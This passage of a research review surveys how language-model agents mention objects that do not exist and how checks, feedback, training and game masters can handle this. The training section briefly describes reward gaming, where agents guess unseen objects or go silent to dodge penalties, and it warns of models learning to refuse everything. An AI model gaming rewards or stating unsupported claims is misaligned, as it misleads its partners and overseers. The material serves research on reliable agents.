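Telling the models which objects were missing helped far more than a general warning. This specific feedback almost eliminated distractors, which the models could drop without changing the task. It worked less well when the scene contained nothing the task needed, and the models still mentioned between a quarter and two fifths of the missing objects, either by repeating ones from the correction or by adding others.

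The results are less encouraging on the other measure, the share of all mentioned objects that were absent. In the contradictory scenes, specific feedback did about as well as general feedback for Llama (17.2% versus 19.4%) and Gemma (38.2% versus 38.8%), and slightly worse for Qwen (20.8% versus 18.9%). This would happen if specific feedback mainly made the answers shorter. Neither measure shows whether the corrected goals made sense.

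Some models identify a missing object without being told and include it anyway. Chakraborty and colleagues print the reasoning of a small Qwen model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote that the washing machine was not on the list but that the task implied one, and then added, "So I should probably include it as a relevant object". Telling such a model that the object is missing may not help. If its second answer still includes the washing machine, the program should discard that answer and send a fixed reply, such as "I can't find a washing machine."

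The feedback also has to match what the agent can know. In the house with the closed door, "You have not seen a kettle" is accurate and still lets A go and look, whereas "The scene does not contain a kettle" would be false.

### Testing a plan on a scene graph

A program can find errors in a plan by simulating each step. *SayPlan* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2023) did this with scene graphs of an office floor and a three-story house. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and the program carried it out on the graph. If a step was impossible, such as taking a banana from a closed fridge, the program returned a short error message and GPT-4 tried again, up to five times.

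On long tasks, 86.6% of SayPlan's plans were executable, compared with 13.3% when GPT-4 wrote the whole plan without checks. SayPlan also left the route between rooms to a conventional path planner, but with the path planner and no checks, none of the long plans were executable. An executable plan can still be wrong, and raters judged only 73.3% of SayPlan's long plans correct.

The evidence on invented objects and places is much weaker. Invented items remained in 6.67% of SayPlan's plans, compared with 10% for each of the two versions without checks. The published percentages fit a total of 30 tasks, which would make the difference two plans versus three. SayPlan also relied on a finished graph in which nothing moved unless the robot moved it. It consistently failed at searches such as "Find me a bathroom with no toilet".

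*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to fix errors that have an obvious remedy, without asking the language model. The program stores the conditions for each action. To grasp a potato, for instance, the robot must be near it and have a free gripper, and any container holding the potato must be open. If the potato is in a closed fridge and the plan omits opening it, the program inserts that step and another to close the fridge afterwards. It returns to the language model only for problems it can't repair this way.

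They compared the parts of this method on 100 long household tasks:

| Planner | No check | Errors returned to the model | Automatic repairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 21.8% | 55.4% | 67.7% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 76.4% | 76.2% | 91.8% |

Larger models needed the checks too. On 100 instructions that each combined several tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 24.6% of the time without GAVEL and 99.2% with it. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 38.6% to 99.4%.

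These results do not show that GAVEL would catch a request for something missing, because the researchers had already confirmed that every task was possible. Some features of its design would make such requests hard to catch. If an instruction mentions the potato in the fridge, the program adds a potato in the fridge to its graph as a fact. A plan to fetch it then passes the check even if the fridge is empty. When an object's location is unknown, the program divides a total probability of 1 among the rooms the robot can reach, leaving none for the possibility that the object doesn't exist.

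Reading the instruction was also the largest remaining source of error. In a test with 500 instructions, 21 of the 38 failures happened because the program extracted the wrong objects from the text. Only 5 of the plans were impossible to execute. A message checker would have to extract objects from much less predictable text.

### Checking one message

Suppose A is in the kitchen and is about to send B this message:

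"I'll fill the kettle in the next room and leave the mug by the sink. There's no stove, so have you seen a microwave?"

A has seen the table, the cup and the sink, and B has told A about the lamp in the hallway. Nobody has opened the door to the third room. A full check would follow these steps.

The program first lists the objects the message mentions, which are the kettle, mug, sink, stove and microwave. A search for handles would find none of them, and the same kind of search caught only 15% of mentions in Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's free messages, so the program needs a language model for this step.

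Next, the check matches each phrase to A's record by meaning. "The mug" is almost certainly the cup, because the kitchen has only one. If there were two cups, A should ask which one B means or describe the one it has in mind. Models seldom do this without prompting. Yeke and colleagues found that six models abstained, on average, on 2.6% of instructions that could refer to several objects in view and 41.3% of instructions that named a missing object.

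The check then classifies each mention of an object as a claim that the object exists, a denial that it exists or a question about it. SayCan and SayPlan had trouble with negation, which suggests testing this step separately.

Finally, the check looks for the source of each claim in A's log and decides what to do:

| Phrase | What the message does | Support in A's log | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
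| the kettle | presents it as existing | none | hedge, or ask B |
| the mug | presents it as existing | A has seen the cup | send, perhaps as "the cup" |
| the sink | presents it as existing | A has seen it | send |
| no stove | denies there is one | A has seen only the kitchen | rewrite to cover only the kitchen |
| a microwave | asks about it | none needed | send |

The corrected message might be: "I haven't seen a kettle yet, so I'll check the next room. I'll leave the cup by the sink. There's no stove in the kitchen. Have you seen a microwave?"

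If B had already reported the kettle, A could write "the kettle you saw", so that B could correct a misunderstanding. The program should also check the rewritten message, because a model may introduce a new object while removing an old one.

Checking against the simulator's full record would be simpler, but it would let A's guess about the kettle through.

The check covers objects but not events. If A had written "I've filled the kettle", the program would also need a record of A's actions and their results, like the one Rao and colleagues added to the prompts of their Minecraft characters.

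Researchers have published the parts of this procedure separately, but none of the studies discussed here tests them all together on live conversation. If each of the four steps were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, the whole check would handle a given mention correctly only about 81% of the time. Hedging when in doubt would reduce the harm from mistakes, but if A hedges about everything, B can no longer tell which claims to trust.

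### Treating a message as evidence

An agent may also receive unchecked messages from partners, and must then decide how much to believe them. *Language as a Sensor* (Naveen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets a robot use what people tell it much as it uses camera readings.

The robot has an old map of the furniture, and a user tells it "I left my backpack on the table." If there are two tables, the program considers both readings of the sentence:

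P(location | message) = Σ P(location | reading) × P(reading | message)

A language model estimates how likely each reading is. A separate trained network turns each reading into a spread of likely positions on or near the table. As the robot moves, the program combines these probabilities with what the camera detects, so if the first table is empty, the second becomes more likely.

The method depends on the program not underestimating the uncertainty in its interpretation. When the researchers used a language model instead of the trained network to estimate positions and their uncertainty, its errors were about five times as large as the estimated uncertainty implied, even in familiar scenes. In 44 simulated runs in which the robot eventually saw the object, all three systems that used such estimates did worse on average than a robot that ignored the message. With the trained network, the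 robot did much better than with the camera alone.

In the 10 runs where the camera never saw the object, however, the overconfident systems had better average scores than the camera alone. With so few runs, the differences could be chance, but even a poor interpretation may help when the robot has no other information.

Naveen and colleagues model where the object is, but they assume that it exists and that the speaker is reliable. An agent whose partner sometimes invents objects would have to drop both assumptions. Bayes' rule gives a simple way to do it. If A mentions a stove, B can update the odds that there is one:

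new odds = old odds × P(A mentions it if it exists) / P(A mentions it if it does not)

Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that the unopened room has a stove. If A is three times as likely to mention a stove when there is one as when there isn't, A's mention of a stove should raise the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If A mentions stoves just as often when there isn't one, the message should not change B's estimate. A developer could use logs of earlier simulator runs to estimate how much more often A mentions a stove when there is one.

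Repeated claims can mislead the method of Naveen and colleagues because it treats each message as independent evidence. That is reasonable if two people saw the backpack separately. But if two other agents just repeat A's claim about the stove, counting all three messages would raise the probability to 96%, although nobody has seen a stove. The same mistake would have made the agents on the empty grid almost certain that their cave existed.

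To avoid this, the program has to store the original source of each claim. B's record might then read "stove, third room, reported by A, not observed by A", and repeating A's claim would add no evidence. An agent with query tools like Thea's could look up this entry before acting on the claim.

The source of a report may matter even when the report is true. The weakest model in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* did worst when it received its partner's knowledge of objects but could not see what the partner was doing. The program had merged this knowledge into the model's record without marking its source, and the researchers suspect that the model could not identify which changes its partner had made. They recommend labeling shared observations with their source but did not test this.

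### Teaching the agent to decline, ask or look

Training could leave fewer errors for these safeguards to catch. Some systems already learn from their environment, but the learning often happens outside the language model. In SayCan, for example, only the networks that controlled the robot and estimated its chance of success were trained this way. Zhou and colleagues trained the language models themselves but did not count false references.

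For examples of declining and asking, the most relevant results here come from prompts. Besides the written rules that raised abstention so sharply, Yeke and colleagues tried a set of examples with at least one case of abstaining for each type of problem, alone and together with the rules. They measured how often two models abstained on 1,000 instructions that called for it:

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
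|---|---|---|
| original | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| with rules | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| with examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| with both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

Adding examples to the prompt had a large effect on its own, so training on similar cases might too, without making every prompt longer. But a model trained only on requests it should not carry out could learn to refuse everything. The training data should therefore include "Fill the kettle" in three situations. If the kettle is in view, the agent should fill it. If the kettle is not in view and a room is still unopened, the agent should look for it. If the agent has searched the whole house without finding the kettle, it should report that it can't be found.

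An agent trained with rewards can learn to guess if its mentions are scored against what is actually in the house rather than against its belief set. Suppose nine out of ten simulated houses have a kettle, and the agent gets +1 for mentioning an object that exists and −1 for one that doesn't. Mentioning an unseen kettle then earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. If the program scores mentions against the agent's belief set instead, every such guess gets −1. The agent also needs some reward for useful messages, because otherwise it can avoid all penalties by staying silent.

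*Language as a Sensor* gives a small example of a network successfully trained to produce appropriate uncertainty estimates. The researchers removed each target object from the map and trained the network to predict where it was, penalizing confident errors more heavily. In buildings not seen during training, the network's average error doubled from 0.71 to 1.46 meters, but its uncertainty estimates remained about right. The network only interprets what people write, so this result doesn't show that similar training would make an agent's own messages more reliable.

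### Which method for which error?

The methods miss different errors and need different information:

| Method | What it misses | What it wrongly blocks | Delay | Record it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List or grammar | real but unsuitable objects; anything in free text | naming an absent object to deny it, ask about it or look for it | small for a grammar; a fixed list needs a score for every skill | the agent's skills or observations |
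| Plan check | invented objects that are already in the graph | real objects missing from the graph | small unless the model has to replan | an accurate, current scene graph |
| Message check | mentions it fails to find; false claims about real objects | questions, denials and synonyms it misreads | probably at least one more model call | a log of what the agent saw and was told |
| Cautious recipient | false reports from a partner with a good record | quick action on true reports | time spent going to look | sources and estimates of their reliability |
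| Training or prompting | anything the model still gets wrong | sensible requests, if it learns to refuse too often | none after training; a longer prompt otherwise | the simulator's record, during training only |

Checks add delay mainly because they can require calling the language model again. Qwen3 4B averaged 3.4 attempts and 27.6 seconds per task when errors were returned to it, compared with 9.2 seconds without checks. GAVEL's automatic repairs reduced the time with checks to 15.0 seconds. GPT-5.6 Sol took 16.5 seconds with or without GAVEL, presumably because it rarely needed a second attempt.

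Several extra seconds of checking may not matter to a robot about to cross a house, but they would be awkward in conversation. A game could send a villager's small talk immediately and check only messages a player might act on, such as directions to a cave. Picking out those messages also takes some judgment, but a simple rule could cover places, objects for sale and requests to fetch something.

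A grammar or plan check is the obvious choice for a robot's actions, because the format is fixed and the program can test each step. For messages, the most practical starting point is probably a log that separates what the agent has seen from what others have told it. The message check and the cautious recipient both need this log, and keeping it doesn't require access to the full world state.

A log can't protect against mistakes in perception, such as when the agent records a sofa that isn't there. Someone has to go and look, which is easier if the agent reports where and when it supposedly saw it.

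## Can the world be changed to fit what the agent says?

The remedies so far change what an agent writes or how its partner treats the message. In a simulated world, the program can instead add the missing object, such as a stove that an agent mentions but that does not exist. Some games and simulations already work this way, and people do something similar in ordinary conversation.

### How listeners go along with a speaker

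Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compares a conversation to a baseball game. Both have a "score", which in a conversation includes whatever the participants currently take for granted. In baseball, a batter may walk to first base after four balls (bad pitches). If he walks after three, he has broken the rules and the count stays at three. But if a remark in a conversation depends on an assumption that nobody has made yet, the assumption "springs into existence" unless someone objects. Lewis calls this accommodation, and it is how B can come to take A's nonexistent stove for granted.

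Only the shared assumption comes into existence, though, not the stove. Roberts quotes the philosopher Richmond Thomason on this point in *Accommodation in a language game*: "Acting as if we don't have a flat tire won't repair the flat". Saying something can sometimes make it true, as when someone with the authority to name a ship names it by saying so. A program that creates objects when an agent mentions them gives the agent a similar authority over what its world contains.

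Listeners sometimes refuse to accept what a speaker presupposes. According to von Fintel (2006), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, they tend to go along when they have no view of their own and trust the speaker to know, or when the point matters too little to interrupt over. Speakers should state anything controversial openly instead of presupposing it. "Sorry I'm late, I was parking my car" works even if the listener didn't know about the car, but "I was parking my camel" does not.

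In *How is presupposition accommodation constrained, again?*, Benbaji-Elhadad and Doron dispute the usual explanation that people won't silently accept surprising information. They point out that "I was parking my vehicle. It's a camel" sounds just as odd, although it states the surprising part outright. They think the speaker's mistake is to leave the most urgent news until last, but they don't define "urgent" precisely.

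B trusts A about a room B has never seen, which is an example of von Fintel's first situation and helps explain why false references spread so easily. The camel example is relevant to anyone designing a world that creates objects when an agent mentions them. A stove can probably appear without comment, but the other agents would expect to be told about a dragon.

### A game master that decides what exists

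*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a Google DeepMind library for simulating groups of language-model agents. It borrows from tabletop games such as Dungeons and Dragons, in which one player, the game master, narrates the world and decides what happens in it. In Concordia, the game master is a language model with ordinary code around it.

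An agent describes in plain English what it is trying to do, such as "Alex makes breakfast". The game master decides what happens, which agents notice, and whether any grounded variables change. Grounded variables are quantities the experimenter has chosen to track, such as money, possessions or votes. If Alex tries to spend more than the record allows, the game master can reject the action and tell Alex it was invalid.

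Nobody has to list a stove or eggs before Alex can make breakfast. The event is a random draw from a language model,

e ~ p(· | f(z), a)

where a is the attempted action, z is the game master's current description of the world, and f turns that description into a prompt. If the draw mentions a stove, the program stores the sentence in the game master's memory, and the kitchen now has a stove. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, describe a later version. Its designers can let the game master create whatever its model comes up with, hold it to hard-coded rules, or choose something in between.

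The main mechanic of the game *1001 Nights* is turning words into objects. *Language as Reality* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the player, as Shahrzad, tells stories to a murderous king. GPT-4 plays the King and continues each story. When the King's part mentions a weapon, such as a sword or a shield, the player can click the word to receive the weapon. After collecting four weapons, the player uses them to fight the King.

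Players can't arm themselves just by writing "This is a magic sword". The King has to mention the weapon, and GPT-4 is prompted to include one only where it suits the story. GPT-4 also has to mark each contribution from the player as valid or invalid before continuing. When players at a 2023 games fair mentioned firearms, which don't belong in ancient Persia, the King warned them and asked for a rewrite. Sun and colleagues report that none of the more than 200 players there got the King to break character, though a demonstration at a fair is not a systematic test.

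*I Like Your Story!* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that limits the weapons to a fixed list of keywords in seven categories, so that the developers can prepare 3D models for them. The language model invents each weapon's name, description and power from the story. A player can therefore win a sword with a history that no developer planned, but can't win an object that isn't on the list.

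### One mention, step by step

Suppose the house with the closed door is the setting of a story game. A program that creates objects on mention could handle two of A's messages like this:

| Step | "The stove in the next room is on." | "There's a stove by the sink." |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | a stove in the third room, switched on | a stove in the kitchen |
| Test | the setting allows stoves, and nobody has seen inside the room | A has seen the kitchen, and it has no stove |
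| Decide | accept | reject before B receives the message |
| Record | stove_0, third room, on, created from A's message | no new object |
| Tell | B receives the message, and anyone who opens the door sees the stove | A learns that the kitchen has no stove |

The test depends mainly on what the agents have already observed. The program can put almost anything in a room that nobody has entered, but changing the kitchen would contradict A's record. The program also has to check whether a matching object already exists. If A mentions a kettle in the next room and one is already there, the program should use it instead of adding a second.

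"The stove is *still* on" requires more, because the stove must also have been on earlier. The program can invent an unseen past for the stove, but not one that conflicts with what the agents remember. Similarly, von Fintel says in a passage that Roberts quotes that listeners can't accommodate a claim about what was said earlier in a conversation if they know nobody said it.

Once the program has added the stove, A's message is no longer a false reference. It is still unsupported, but this is not a failure in a story game, because new objects enter the world through unsupported mentions.

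Telling every agent at once would reveal things that some of them shouldn't know. Concordia's game master sends an observation only to the agents it judges to have noticed the event. But all agents, including A, must find the same stove when they look.

### When the game master forgets

A language model that runs the world can make the same mistakes as the agents in it. It may leave out the stove, add a second one, or contradict a record in its own prompt, as some models did in *EnvSimBench*. Concordia's game master looks up past events in a memory much like the one Park and colleagues gave their townspeople. A stove that exists only as a sentence in that memory could disappear from the story whenever the program fails to retrieve the sentence.

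Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's version of a world can drift from the original in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*. They used two text games, the household game ALFWorld (100 tasks) and the science laboratory game SciWorld (40 tasks). An agent attempted each task twice, first in the original game and then with a language model writing the game's replies. The researchers then replayed in the original game the actions the agent had taken in the second attempt.

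| Game | Replies written by | Success in the model's version | Success when replayed in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | a prompted model | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld | a prompted model | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 87.5% | 60% |

The agent completed 93% of the ALFWorld tasks and 85% of the SciWorld tasks when it played the original games. The prompted model therefore made the tasks look slightly easier than they were, but almost none of the ALFWorld solutions worked.

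In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to place two tissue boxes on a coffee table. It typed "put tissuebox 2 on coffeetable 1", a command the original game doesn't support, so the correct reply was "Nothing happens." Instead, the prompted model generated a reply saying that the box was on the table. The agent fetched another box, "put" it down the same way, and received a message that it had succeeded. In effect, the model accommodated the agent's assumption that the command worked, and every later reply was consistent with that mistake.

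Trace2Env, the researchers' own system, separates the model's proposals from the official record. Before the game starts, a model uses recordings of earlier play to compile a reference book of available commands, examples of their results, and rules that seem to hold. During play, the program keeps a list of what is currently true and a log of earlier turns. For each of the agent's actions, the model proposes a reply and a list of changes to the world. The program tries the changes on a copy of the state, checks them against the rules, and saves them only if they pass. In the tissue-box task, Trace2Env correctly replied that nothing had happened. The agent checked what it was carrying, asked for help, learned that the right command was "move", and finished the task.

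The improvement may not come mainly from the explicit state. The prompted model had no reference book, so it may not have known that "put" doesn't work. Most ALFWorld tasks involve placing an object, so that gap alone could have spoiled many of the replays. When Long and colleagues removed only the state tracking, the score fell by about one point out of 100. But in their test the model predicted a computer terminal's next output from an accurate history, so errors could not build up as they would in a long game.

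The checks also have a weakness that would matter in a game that creates objects. By default, when the program rejects a proposal, it discards the changes but still sends the model's reply. If the reply described a new stove, the agent would read about a stove that was not in the record. A game master should write a new reply after a rejection.

### Do players enjoy invention?

Takata and colleagues credited hallucinations with keeping conversation varied, because both increased as the agents' messages reached further. But agents that hear from more neighbors have more to respond to even without hallucinations, so the result doesn't show that hallucinations caused the variety. The researchers also didn't ask readers to judge whether the conversations were good.

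In *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (Figueiredo and Elumeze, 2025), ten people questioned two murder suspects in a spoken detective game that ran on GPT-4o. Each played once with detailed prompts that tightly controlled the characters, and once with short prompts that left more room for improvisation. Players described the tightly controlled version as "steady" but sometimes "on-rails", and the looser one as "livelier" but sometimes confusing. Their average questionnaire ratings showed no reliable difference (4.28 versus 4.07 out of 5), though a study of ten people could easily miss one.

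In a second test, without players, GPT-4o rated replies to 60 scripted questions on scales from 1 to 4. The researchers compared the detailed prompts with a more structured system that looked up relevant facts and character rules before each reply. The structured system scored lower for variety (2.83 versus 3.08) and relevance (2.93 versus 3.28), and it did no better at avoiding contradictions. The same model wrote and rated the replies, so these scores are weaker evidence than the players' comments.

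Neither test counted invented objects. The nearest evidence against invention comes from the Minecraft players who complained when characters were wrong about a chest or their own location. Those players could see the chest, but a player can rarely disprove a suspect's improvised alibi. Players may therefore enjoy invention until it conflicts with something they can check. Creating the invented object would remove some of those conflicts, but no study here compares players' reactions when the object is created and when it is not.

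Sun and colleagues report that feedback from over 200 players of the first *1001 Nights* confirmed that telling stories together with a model can increase engagement. They give few details, and Fu and colleagues leave player studies of the newer version to future work.

### Where the world has to stay as it is

Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) divide the users of systems like Concordia into three groups. Dramatists want a good story, Simulationists want a faithful model of real life, and Evaluationists want a fair test of AI systems. They argue that no scenario can serve all three equally well, because a game master that changes events to suit the story makes the world less consistent.

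Creating objects whenever an agent mentions them suits Dramatists. It would ruin most tests of agents, because an agent that invents a kettle would do as well as one that searches for it. It can also ruin a game with a fixed solution. If a suspect in a murder mystery mentions a second knife and the program adds it, the clues may no longer point to the murderer. Added objects do less harm in Figueiredo and Elumeze's game, because players succeed by reasoning well and don't have to find a single correct answer.

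A simulation meant to test a claim about people can't let the world change to fit what an agent says if the change affects that claim. Suppose researchers want to know how a fishing village shares its catch in a bad year. If an agent mentions savings under the mattress and the game master creates them, the village is no longer short of money, and the researchers learn little about how people handle scarcity. Concordia can prevent this by tracking money as a grounded variable.

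The answer is less clear for smaller details. The 2025 paper counts the game master's ability to fill them in as an advantage, and a detail such as a teapot is unlikely to change the result of a simulated election. But researchers can misjudge which details matter. The 2023 paper recommends running a simulation with many variations of the supposedly irrelevant details, and warns that this can't replace a comparison with real people.

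A robot in a physical home can make a few of its false statements true by acting on them. For example, if it reports a cup on the table when there is none, it can put one there. But if it tells someone that a stove is on in a house without a stove, it can only correct the mistake, because no program can add a stove to a physical home. A program can add a stove to the robot's record, but that makes the record wrong.
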